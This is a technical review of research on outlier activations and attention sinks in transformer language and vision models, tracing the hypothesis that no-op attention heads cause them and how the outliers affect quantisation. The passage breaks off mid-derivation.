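# No-op attention heads as the source of outlier features in transformers

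## How attention writes to the hidden state, and how outliers are measured

Trained transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, contain a few internal values that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call these outliers, or outlier features. They occur in text and image models, and in networks with 22 million parameters as well as 235 billion. They interfere with quantisation, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits so that it runs faster and uses less power. Simply deleting them is not a solution, because the model may need them to work well. When Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, the model's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%.

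*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) traced the outliers to attention heads that learn to do nothing. Later work has tested this idea by changing the architecture and checking whether the outliers disappear and whether the model still performs as well. Both checks depend on how an outlier is defined, which varies between papers.

### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

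A transformer first cuts its input into tokens. Text tokens are words or pieces of words, plus a few special markers, such as the separator that BERT (a 2018 language model from Google) places between sentences. Image tokens are small square patches. An embedding table turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers, called its hidden state, where $d$ is 768 in BERT-base and 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. Each number is an activation, and its place in the list is a dimension (some papers write "feature" or "channel").

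The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block, a small network of its own, works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each computes an output and adds it:

$$h \leftarrow h + F(h)$$

The running sum is the residual stream.

### What an attention head adds

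An attention block has several heads that run in parallel, 12 in BERT-base and 32 in LLaMA2-7B. Each head uses three learned matrices to turn every token's hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determine a score, called a logit, for how much information $i$ receives from $j$. The value of token $j$ is the content passed to $i$.

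$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the three vectors, 64 in BERT-base and 128 in LLaMA2-7B. Softmax, the middle step, turns logits into attention weights. In matrix form, the whole computation is $\text{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})\,V$.

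A further matrix maps each $o_i$ back to $d$ numbers, and the block's output is the sum of the results, with one term per head. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) writes out this sum in full. We can therefore consider separately what each head adds to the residual stream. A head that adds almost nothing on a given input is a no-op head; other papers call it dormant or inactive.

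Softmax makes it hard for a head to produce an output near zero. It divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the weights for any token sum to one and depend only on the differences between logits. If a token attends to four tokens with equal logits, each weight is 0.25, whether the logits are all 10 or all −10. Uniformly low logits therefore still produce an ordinary average of the four value vectors. The head's output is always a weighted average of value vectors, and it comes near zero only if the vectors cancel or if most of the weight lands on a token whose value vector is tiny. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual result in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 papers: when no key matches the query, the surplus weight collects on a few particular tokens.

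Models that generate text from left to right also use a causal mask, which adds minus infinity to the logit of every later token so each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with weight one. BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides, has no causal mask.

### Normalisation

Each layer also contains normalisation steps that keep the numbers in a workable range. LayerNorm takes one token's hidden state, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each dimension by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which the Llama and Qwen model families use, leaves out the mean and the bias:

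$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\, \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j^2}}$$

RMSNorm computes its denominator from the whole vector, so one huge entry changes the normalized values of all the others. Suppose 4,096 entries all have magnitude 0.2, about the median in LLaMA2-7B. With the gain at one, each comes out at magnitude 1. If a single entry is raised to 2,000, it comes out at 64 and the other 4,095 come out at 0.0064. Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove that, before the gain is applied, no output of RMSNorm can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, which is 64 for $d = 4{,}096$.

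The position of the normalisation step also matters. The original transformer and BERT normalise after each addition, $h \leftarrow \text{LN}(h + F(h))$, which is called post-norm. Most large language models instead use pre-norm, which normalises before the block, $h \leftarrow h + F(\text{LN}(h))$ (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*). Pre-norm rescales only the copy that enters the block, so the residual stream remains a plain sum. If a block adds 2,000 to some dimension, the 2,000 stays there until another block adds something close to −2,000.

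### Two kinds of outlier

Bondarenko and colleagues count a value as an outlier if it is more than six standard deviations from the mean of its activation tensor, which contains the values for every token and dimension at one point in the network. Some dimensions contain outliers repeatedly, across layers and inputs, and these are called outlier dimensions. The six-standard-deviation rule doesn't show whether such a dimension is large on a few tokens or on nearly all of them.

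Massive activations appear on only a handful of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues, who coined the term, count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four in a short input, out of about 40,000 activations. All four were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median was 0.2.

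A residual sink is a dimension of the residual stream that is large on almost every token. The name comes from *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its values can be far smaller than those of massive activations. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, no value in the residual stream exceeds 38.5 and there are no prominent massive activations, but dimension 1572 is consistently the largest across tokens.

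There is decent evidence that widespread outlier dimensions and massive activations are separate. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for the widespread kind in two Llama models, using a definition that Tim Dettmers and colleagues proposed in 2022. It requires a magnitude above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6% of the tokens, in over 90 of 100 test sequences. They found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the 13-billion-parameter version, and none of them held a massive activation. But one dimension can hold both kinds. In Qwen3-235B, a much larger Alibaba model, Qiu and colleagues saw dimensions 1806 and 1423 pass 1,000 on the first token, and dimension 1423 was also large on most of the other tokens. They also found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS has residual sinks, which are the widespread kind, but no massive activations. An architecture can evidently lose one kind and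 keep the other, so a report that outliers have disappeared is incomplete unless it specifies which kind. Qiu and colleagues group the BERT outliers behind the 2023 argument largely with the massive activations.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many heads, whatever its meaning. Typical examples are the first token of a text, punctuation, BERT's separator token and patches of image background. The term is easy to confuse with "massive activation", which means a very large value in the residual stream, because in ordinary pre-norm language models the sink tokens are often the same tokens that have massive activations.

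### Measuring sinks

The usual measure is the sink ratio, from Gu and colleagues. For each head they average the weight that all $T$ tokens of a sequence place on the first token:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}$$

A head counts as a sink head if $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.3, and the sink ratio is the share of such heads among all heads in all layers. The measurements use $T = 64$. At that length, a causal head that spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it would score about 0.07, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Most heads in well-known models exceed the threshold: 99% in LLaMA3-8B, 97% in Mistral-7B, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in the older GPT2-XL. When the text was a single token repeated 64 times, the ratio in the Llama and Mistral models dropped to zero, because every position then has the same hidden state and none stands out.

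Gu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to pick the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it was strict and fairly insensitive to sequence length. The exact value seems to matter little, since *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), a study of how position encoding and other factors affect sinks, found the same overall trends at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

Other differences in the definition need more care. Sun, Canziani and colleagues keep the threshold of 0.3 and the 64 tokens but count a head if any position in the first half of the sequence passes, so on the same model and text their ratio is at least as high as the original. Su and colleagues instead call a token a sink if its total incoming attention exceeds the average token's by a large factor, such as 1,000. Every token distributes exactly one unit of attention, so the average is always one, and a sink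 at that factor would need more than 1,000 units. No token in a 64-token sequence could qualify, because the whole sequence has only 64 units.

### Measuring outliers and performance

Most experiments that build on the 2023 work use two measures of outliers. The first is the maximum infinity norm, which is the largest absolute activation, averaged over a validation set. Bondarenko and colleagues measure it at the output of the attention layers and get 735 for BERT-base. Other papers report the largest value in the residual stream, so figures from different papers do not always come from the same place in the network.

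The second is kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\text{mean}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A normal distribution has kurtosis 3. BERT-base averages 3,076 across its layers. To see what such a number means, suppose a small share $p$ of the entries equal some huge value $M$ and the rest are negligible. The variance is then about $pM^2$ and the fourth moment about $pM^4$, so the kurtosis is about $1/p$, and $M$ has dropped out. A kurtosis of 3,076 is roughly what one extreme entry in 3,000 would produce. Kurtosis thus responds mostly to how rare the extremes are, and the infinity norm to how big they are, and the two need not move together.

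Neither number distinguishes between the two kinds of outlier. The infinity norm is especially poor at this because it is just the largest absolute value, so a residual sink of 40 does not affect it when a massive activation of 2,000 is present.

Most language-model studies report performance as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct token. Lower is better. BERT-base scores 4.49, about the uncertainty of a choice among four or five equally likely words. Because BERT predicts missing words from context on both sides, its score is not comparable with the perplexity of a model that uses only the preceding text. Some papers report the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity; a difference of 0.01 in loss is about 1% in perplexity.

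### What an outlier does to quantisation

W8A8 perplexity is the same score after somebody has converted both the weights and the activations to 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer has 256 levels, with 255 steps between them. The quantiser that Bondarenko and colleagues use replaces each value $x$ by

$$\hat{x} = s\left(\text{clip}\left(\text{round}(x/s) + z,\; 0,\; 255\right) - z\right)$$

where $s$ is the size of a step and $z$ is the integer that stands for zero. A single $s$ serves a whole activation tensor.

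If the activations range from −735 to 735, dividing that range into 255 steps makes each step about 5.8. Everything between −2.9 and 2.9 rounds to zero, including 1 and −2, while 4 rounds to 5.8. If the ordinary activations lie near 1, a single outlier causes nearly all of them to round to zero.

Setting the range from −10 to 10 instead shrinks the step to 0.078, so a value of 1 is stored as 1.02. But the quantiser now clips 735 to 10, and such clipping also badly hurts a network's performance. When outliers are strong, often no range keeps both the rounding error and the clipping error small. For example, BERT-base's perplexity rose from 4.49 to 1,294 under W8A8, with a standard deviation of 1,046 between runs.

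The damage from quantisation depends on the number format and on how many values share a step size. If each token had its own step size, a massive activation would ruin only its own token, while a residual sink, which is present on every token, would still coarsen all of them. Qiu and colleagues also use the label W8A8, but for a much gentler test than the integer version that broke BERT. They use 8-bit floating-point numbers, whose steps are finer for small values than for large ones, and a separate scale for each token's activations. Quantisation in that format changed their results relatively little, so they went down to 4 bits to see a clear effect.

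## Two separate observations, 2019 to 2022

The idea that attention heads do nothing is older than the idea that they cause outliers. In 2019, researchers studying what BERT's heads had learned about language noticed that many heads attend mostly to separators and punctuation. From 2021 on, researchers deleting parts of transformers or quantising them came across a few dimensions with very large values. For several years, researchers largely treated the two observations as separate subjects.

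### Heads that attend to separators and punctuation

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 random Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. Each passage had at most 128 tokens and consisted of an opening marker, a paragraph, a separator, the next paragraph and a second separator. The two separators would together receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half. Heads in the early layers attended more to the opening marker, and heads in the last layers attended more to full stops and commas.

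The two kinds of marker appear in every input, and BERT's training never hides them. Full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". Clark and colleagues thought this might be why the model treats these tokens differently.

Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to the separator is a "no-op" for cases where a head's function does not apply. Their evidence came from heads with a known function. For example, the tenth head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and it picks the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40% for always choosing the word two places back. When the current word isn't a noun, and so has no such verb, the head mostly attends to the separator. There was evidence against another possible explanation, that the separator collects a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read. The separator would have to attend broadly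 to the paragraph to do this, but it puts more than 90% of its attention on itself and the other separator.

They then checked this with gradients. The gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to one attention weight $a_{ij}$ measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Attention to the separator becomes high in layer 5, and from the same layer on its gradients are very small. Attending a bit more or a bit less to the separator therefore makes little difference to BERT's predictions. The reason becomes clearer if we write the gradient out. Since $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$,

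$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

For a given head and token $i$, the first factor is the same whichever token $j$ receives the attention. If the gradient is small for the separator in particular, the separator's value vector either is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the loss.

This is good evidence that attention to the separator adds little, but the test covers only small changes to one weight at a time. Because the weights sum to one, attention removed from the separator must go to other tokens, whose value vectors may matter a lot. So we can't infer from this test what would happen if a head could not use the separator at all.

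Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a token's contribution depends on the length of its transformed vector as well as on its attention weight. When they measured both, they found that the special tokens contributed little in BERT, despite their large weights. They presented this as a correction to earlier studies, but it also fits the no-op reading well.

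GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that generates text from left to right, showed the same behaviour on a different token. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) examined 100,000 sentences and found that 57% of attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence, with an average of over 97% in some heads. The paper called this "null attention" and excluded it from the analysis as uninformative. A related paper, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), suggested giving the model a dedicated null position to receive such attention, so that the attention maps would be easier to read. It left open whether this would improve performance.

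### A different reading of the same pattern

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, saw much the same pattern but did not call it a no-op. They studied BERT models that had each been fine-tuned, or trained further, on one of seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They sorted about 400 attention maps into five types by hand and trained a small network to classify the rest. In the "vertical" type, which made up 30% of the hand-labelled sample, nearly all tokens attend to the same few tokens, producing vertical stripes on the map.

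The stripes fell almost exclusively on the opening marker, which was more prominent in early layers, and the separator, which was more prominent in later ones. The researchers had expected some stripes to fall on linguistically meaningful words such as nouns, verbs or negations. In the final layer, the opening marker attended most to the separator on most tasks and to punctuation on three.

Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled heads, one at a time or a whole layer at once. Some heads lowered the score, and disabling one of them could raise it by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Disabling the entire first layer raised the score on RTE, the smallest data set, by 3.2 points. They concluded that BERT has more parameters than it needs.

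These results give only limited support for no-op heads. Kovaleva and colleagues "disabled" a head by giving every token the same attention weight, $1/L$ for an input of $L$ tokens. Such a head still adds the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream. The experiment therefore shows that the model can often do without a head's learned attention pattern, but not that the head was adding nothing.

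### A few dimensions the model needs

The work on outliers started from pruning, which means setting weights to zero to make a model smaller. Researchers had found that they could prune BERT heavily without much harm, but Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found an exception in *BERT Busters*. Three of the four authors had co-written the 2019 paper on attention patterns.

"BERT Busters" looked for outliers in the weights rather than the activations. It flagged a dimension if both its gain and its bias in the LayerNorm that ends each BERT layer were at least three standard deviations from the mean, in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, two dimensions met this test, 308 and 381. The paper then removed both from every layer's output by setting their gains and biases to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

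Removing two outlier dimensions raised BERT-base's loss on a set of Wikipedia articles from 2.30 to 4.53, and its perplexity from about 10 to about 93. Removing two random dimensions gave a loss of 2.31. The loss of RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, rose more, from 1.99 to 7.85. The damage depended on the large weights being in the same dimension throughout the network, not just on their size. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the same number of weights but chose the largest individual LayerNorm biases wherever they occurred, along with the matching gains, the loss rose only to 3.42.

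Removing the two dimensions also harmed fine-tuned models. On STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, the score fell by 44.1 points from 88.8. Removing them before fine-tuning instead lowered the STS-B score by only 1.6 points, and no task lost more than 2.9. The model can evidently learn most tasks without these dimensions if it is able to adjust during fine-tuning, so the large drops occurred partly because the other weights had come to rely on them.

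To see when the outliers appear, Kovaleva and colleagues trained a smaller BERT with 8 layers. The gain and bias of one dimension began to diverge from the rest after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss started to fall. The researchers left open whether the two events were causally related and why the outliers emerged at all.

### How outliers broke quantisation

In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort approached the subject as an engineering problem, two years before they made their no-op argument. When they converted the weights and activations of fine-tuned BERT-base models to 8-bit integers, the average score on eight GLUE tasks fell from 83.06 to 71.03. When they converted only the weights, the average was 83.23, so converting the activations caused nearly all of the drop. Accuracy barely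 changed on SST-2, which tests whether a film review is positive, but fell from 84.91% to 50.31% on MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another.

They located the problem by quantising all activations except one kind at a time, with the weights left in full precision. Quantising every activation reduced MNLI accuracy to 42.67%. Leaving the softmax outputs unquantised raised it only to 50.35%, but leaving the residual sum after each feed-forward block unquantised restored it to 82.56%. Doing so only in layers 10 and 11 gave 81.24%. In these layers, the feed-forward output had a far wider range than the input. Outliers appeared in the same few dimensions and tended to coincide with separator tokens.

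Two of their remedies worked on already trained models. One kept 36 of the 161 activation tensors at 16 bits, which brought the GLUE average to 82.43. The other sorted the dimensions by range, split them into six groups and gave each group its own step size, which brought the average to 82.45. Both leave the outliers in the model but limit the error they cause in other values.

An appendix to the paper nearly connected the two lines of work. Bondarenko and colleagues followed the outliers into the next attention layer and looked at one head in layer 11 on one input. Most tokens attended to the separator, and a few dimensions of the queries and keys determined this pattern. They cited the 2019 no-op interpretation and hypothesised that the outliers "merely help to facilitate this behavior". They suggested that outliers grow so large because the fully connected layers are large and training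 is long, with nothing to keep activations small. This evidence is weak, and they did not test the idea further in that paper.

### Outliers and frequent tokens

The tokens with unusual values were often the ones the heads attended to. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) examined "rogue" dimensions, the few that dominate measures of similarity between hidden states. They respond especially strongly to full stops and to whatever token comes first. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the hidden states of any two first tokens have a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere in the input. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The first token's hidden state in these layers is therefore almost the same regardless of which word it is.

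Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that the common factor is how often a token occurs in the training data. They confirmed that removing dimensions 308 and 381 damages the model, then compared the size of each token's values in those dimensions with its frequency. The correlation was much higher than for random dimensions, although it varied by layer. It was strongest for dimension 381 in the middle layers, where removing the dimension also did the most damage, but for 308 it was strongest in the early layers, while removal did the most damage near the end.

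Zeroing the two outliers removed the vertical stripes in layer 10 from the attention maps of an example input. Across 1,500 longer text samples, tokens with large values in the outlier dimensions also tended to receive more attention from other tokens, while the correlation for random dimensions was about zero. This is much better evidence of a connection than an observation of a single head. The zeroing result also shows that the outliers affect the attention pattern, since heads lose their focus on the special tokens without them.

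To test whether token frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three small BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. The second model saw roughly a tenth as many separators as the first. For the third, they replaced half the occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. The table shows accuracy on MNLI before and after they removed each model's most damaging outlier dimension.

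| Training text | Full model | Outlier removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 |
| One separator per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 |
| Separator after every sentence, common tokens made rarer | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 |

The third model's results support the frequency explanation, but Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that part of the smaller drop could be because the model was worse to begin with. The second model's results fit the explanation less well. Making the separator ten times rarer left one damaging outlier instead of two, but removing that outlier did more than twice the harm. They suggest that a model with only one outlier relies on it more heavily. The experiment also measures how much a model depends on an outlier, not how large the outlier is.

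Puccetti and colleagues concluded that skewed word frequencies, rather than the transformer architecture itself, produce the outliers. Consistent with this, they found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found two in a Vision Transformer, and removing them lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%. Image patches have no vocabulary, so word frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

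### Outliers in larger models

BERT-base is small by later standards. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tracked outliers in ten left-to-right language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It used the definition of widespread outlier dimensions given earlier. The cut-off was set at a magnitude of 6 because keeping everything above that in higher precision was enough to stop quantisation from hurting perplexity.

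Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions with them rose from 35% to 75%. Ordinary 8-bit quantisation began to fail at around the same size. The simplest method raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the quantised 6.7-billion-parameter model's 14.59.

The jump is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the two models come from different training setups. The 6-billion-parameter model is GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model is from Meta. When Dettmers and colleagues arranged the models by perplexity instead of size, the outliers spread smoothly as the models got better. They took this to mean that size is only one of several factors that affect how far outliers spread, including the amount and quality of training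 data.

For a text of 2,048 tokens, the 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outliers, all in six dimensions. Zeroing the outlier dimensions raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. Zeroing the outlier dimensions also reduced the largest attention weight that a token gives to any other, from about 40% on average to about 20%. Because the outliers were confined to so few dimensions, Dettmers and colleagues could multiply those dimensions in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits. This method kept the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity at 12.45.

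These outliers are widespread, whereas the strongest ones in the 2021 quantisation study coincided with separators. Researchers at the time called both "outliers", but evidence about one kind doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

### The missing test

By the end of 2022, researchers had shown that removing outliers changes where heads attend, but nobody had shown that no-op heads cause outliers to grow. Zeroing a dimension in a trained model cannot settle this, because it shows what the outlier does after training, not why training produced it. Puccetti and colleagues did train new models, but they changed the text and kept the attention mechanism the same. Nobody had yet changed the attention mechanism so that a head could easily output nothing, trained a model with it from scratch, and checked whether the outliers still appeared. Bondarenko and colleagues did this in 2023.

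## The 2023 argument that heads doing nothing create outliers

Before changing the attention mechanism, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort of Qualcomm AI Research looked for a link between outliers and no-op heads in ordinary trained models. In June 2023 they described their observations of one language model and one vision model, and proposed a four-step explanation of how such heads create outliers.

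### Outliers and attention in BERT

Bondarenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, the sentence-pair task on which 8-bit quantisation had badly hurt performance in their 2021 work. They ran the task's validation set through the model and recorded every outlier in the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 10 and 11. All the outliers fell in seven of the 768 dimensions: 123, 180, 225, 308, 381, 526 and 720. Most were in 180 and 720. Dimensions 308 and 381 were the two whose removal had badly damaged BERT in the pruning experiments. Those experiments had not identified 180 or 720, probably because the search was for unusual normalisation weights rather than large activations.

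More than 97% of the outliers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. The paper does not report what share of these tokens carried an outlier.

Bondarenko and colleagues then matched dimensions to heads. BERT-base has 12 heads that each work with 64 numbers, so they assigned dimensions 0 to 63 to head 1, 64 to 127 to head 2, and so on. Dimension 180 is therefore in head 3 and dimension 720 in head 12. For both heads, they plotted the attention weights, the value vectors and the product of the two on several inputs.

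On some inputs, head 3 put almost all its attention on separators and punctuation, whose value vectors were small. The product of the attention weights and value vectors was close to zero, so the head added little more than noise to the hidden state. On other inputs, the head gave much of its attention to these tokens but some to ordinary words, which produced a partial update. These plots suggest that the separator's value vector is short, rather than merely pointing in a harmless direction. The 2019 gradient test had left both possibilities open.

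The plots show that head 3 often does nothing, but matching dimensions to heads by number does not show that it relies on dimension 180 to do so. Entries 128 to 191 belong to head 3 only inside the attention block, where the heads' outputs are concatenated. Each head computes its queries, keys and values from all 768 entries of the hidden state, so an outlier in dimension 180 can influence any of them. The layer-11 head that Bondarenko and colleagues examined in 2021 is better evidence for such a link, because a few dimensions determined its attention to the separator.

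For comparison, the 2023 paper also plots heads and layers without strong outliers, but only for a single input and without statistics. When Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT themselves, they found similar patterns in several heads, and the random starting weights determined which ones.

### The same pattern in images

The second model was ViT-S/16, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. It splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, so its input has no punctuation or separators. More than 99% of its outliers fell in ten dimensions, mainly 48 and 43, and the strongest appeared in layers 10 and 11. The outliers occurred in patches with little content, such as plain background. In the following layer, the first attention head gave most of its attention to the same patches.

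These patches also had distinctly smaller value vectors than the rest, although not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues suggested that the model's smaller size or shorter training might explain the difference.

The evidence that the patches are background is partly indirect. Across the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the outliers cluster at the edges of the image. The photographed object is usually in the centre, so an edge patch is likely to be background. But the outliers could also cluster there because of the patches' position, and averages over the dataset cannot distinguish between these explanations.

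### The four steps

Bondarenko and colleagues explained both sets of observations as follows:

1. Some heads work best if they leave certain tokens unchanged. They learn to put most of their attention on a few common tokens that carry little information, and the model learns small value vectors for those tokens.
2. All other tokens must then get weights near zero. Softmax produces such weights only if the logits cover a wide range.
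3. Normalisation shrinks outliers before they reach the attention block. The feed-forward block in the previous layer must therefore write a very large value to produce a wide enough range of logits.
4. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so there is always a gradient towards a still wider range. The outliers keep growing for as long as training continues.

The 2023 paper reports observations of the attention pattern, the small value vectors and the large feed-forward outputs. The softmax formula implies that weights near zero need a wide range of logits and that exact zeros are impossible. The causal links are inferred. The paper has no measurements of how logits or outliers change during training, so its claim that outliers keep growing was a prediction.

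### Do the heads have nothing to do?

A head that attends to separators could be doing something useful that the plots do not show. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, built a small task in which they knew when the head was needed. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on artificial text made from 64 characters. Usually the next character depended only on the current one, so the feed-forward block could learn to predict it alone. But after any of three trigger characters, the text repeated the character before the trigger, and the model needed attention to find it.

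The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the opening marker, which had the smallest value vector, everywhere else. When Guo and colleagues removed the attention block's output, predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before, but predictions after triggers became worse than random guessing. In this task, then, the sink appeared only where the head's output wasn't needed for prediction.

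They also found that head 25 in layer 16 of LLaMA2-7B behaves like this on real text. It attends to the sink on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. This supports the first step well, at least for one head in a large model.

The one-layer model had an attention sink and a small value vector, but no unusually large values in its residual stream. Two-layer models didn't have these large values either. The smallest model that did had two full layers and an extra feed-forward block. A need for no-ops, together with softmax, was therefore not enough to produce outliers.

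Some later theory also assumes the first step rather than deriving it. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) assumes that attention adds almost nothing at some positions and that a token with a small value vector is available.

### How wide the range of logits must be

We can work out the gap that softmax needs. The following is arithmetic, not a measurement. Take 128 tokens, the sequence length used for BERT in the 2023 experiments, and suppose that one sink has a logit higher by $g$ than the other 127, which are all equal. The total weight left for the other tokens is

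$$\varepsilon = \frac{127}{e^{g} + 127}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \ln 127 + \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The gap must be about 9.4 to leave a total weight of 0.01 on the others, and about 11.75 to leave 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 to the gap, and an exact zero would need an infinite gap.

Gaps of 9 or 12 are not very large. BERT divides the dot product of a query and a key by 8, so a gap of 9.4 corresponds to a difference of about 75 between dot products. A query and a key with 64 entries each, all of magnitude 1.09 and with matching signs, have a dot product of 76. If the other keys were at right angles to the query, their dot products with it would be 0, and the difference would be large enough. Softmax therefore doesn't require a value in the hundreds anywhere in the network. The model could also widen the gap by increasing the weights that produce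 queries and keys.

An outlier may still be a convenient way to get the gap, because it marks the sink token with a signal that every query can respond to. Su and colleagues report that tokens with outliers show strong alignment in particular dimensions of their queries and keys. This convenience might lead training to favour outliers, but it does not make them necessary.

In a simplified version of their task, Guo and colleagues proved that the loss can reach its minimum without a large gap if the sink's value vector cancels the average of the other value vectors. This cancellation works because the proof assumes that each character occurs equally often in every context. In real text the average changes between contexts, so a fixed value vector could not cancel it reliably. Their trained models still developed a large gap.

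### What normalisation does to an outlier

Normalisation is what turns a moderate gap into a large activation in the 2023 argument. Suppose that 767 of BERT-base's 768 entries have magnitude 1 and average zero, and that the remaining entry is an outlier. Before LayerNorm applies its gain and bias, the arithmetic gives:

| Outlier before normalisation | Outlier after | Ordinary entry after |
|---|---|---|
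| 10 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 20.3 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 26.7 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 27.6 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 27.7 | 0.03 |

The third step holds for the first few rows. If a head needs a normalised value of 20, the earlier layers must write about 30, and to raise the normalised value to 27 they must write more than three times as much. But no normalised entry can exceed the square root of the width, which is 27.7 here, and an outlier of 100 already produces a value within 4% of this limit.

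Increasing the outlier beyond 100 therefore barely changes the logits. Suppose an outlier of 100 produces a gap of 9.4, and the gap is proportional to the normalised value. An outlier of 1,000 would raise the gap to only 9.8 and reduce the weight on the other tokens from 0.01 to about 0.007. To reduce that weight to 0.001, the gap would have to grow by about a quarter. No outlier could achieve this on its own, so the model would need a larger gain, or larger query and key weights.

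The outliers in large language models are far beyond this point. In LLaMA2-7B, where the limit is 64, normalisation would already turn an outlier of 60 into 62.6 if all the other entries had the median magnitude of 0.2. The largest outlier measured was 2,622. The third step may therefore explain why a model has outliers hundreds of times larger than ordinary values, but not why they are more than ten thousand times larger.

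The last column of the table suggests that continued growth of the outlier has another effect. As the outlier rises from 100 to 1,000, the ordinary entries shrink almost tenfold, and the sink's normalised hidden state becomes nearly the same in every text. If the value matrix gives little weight to the outlier dimension, the sink's value vector also shrinks, which is useful for a no-op. On this reading, very large outliers would serve mainly to keep the value vector small rather than to widen the gap. Bondarenko and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

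They note that the third step also applies to pre-norm models such as GPT. In these models, any earlier layer could have written the large value, and later studies traced which blocks write it.

### Does the growth ever stop?

The fourth step says that softmax always sends back a gradient that makes outliers grow. Its mathematical basis is that every softmax output changes when any logit changes. To see what this implies for the sink, let $v_s$ be its value vector and $\bar{v}$ the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the gap is

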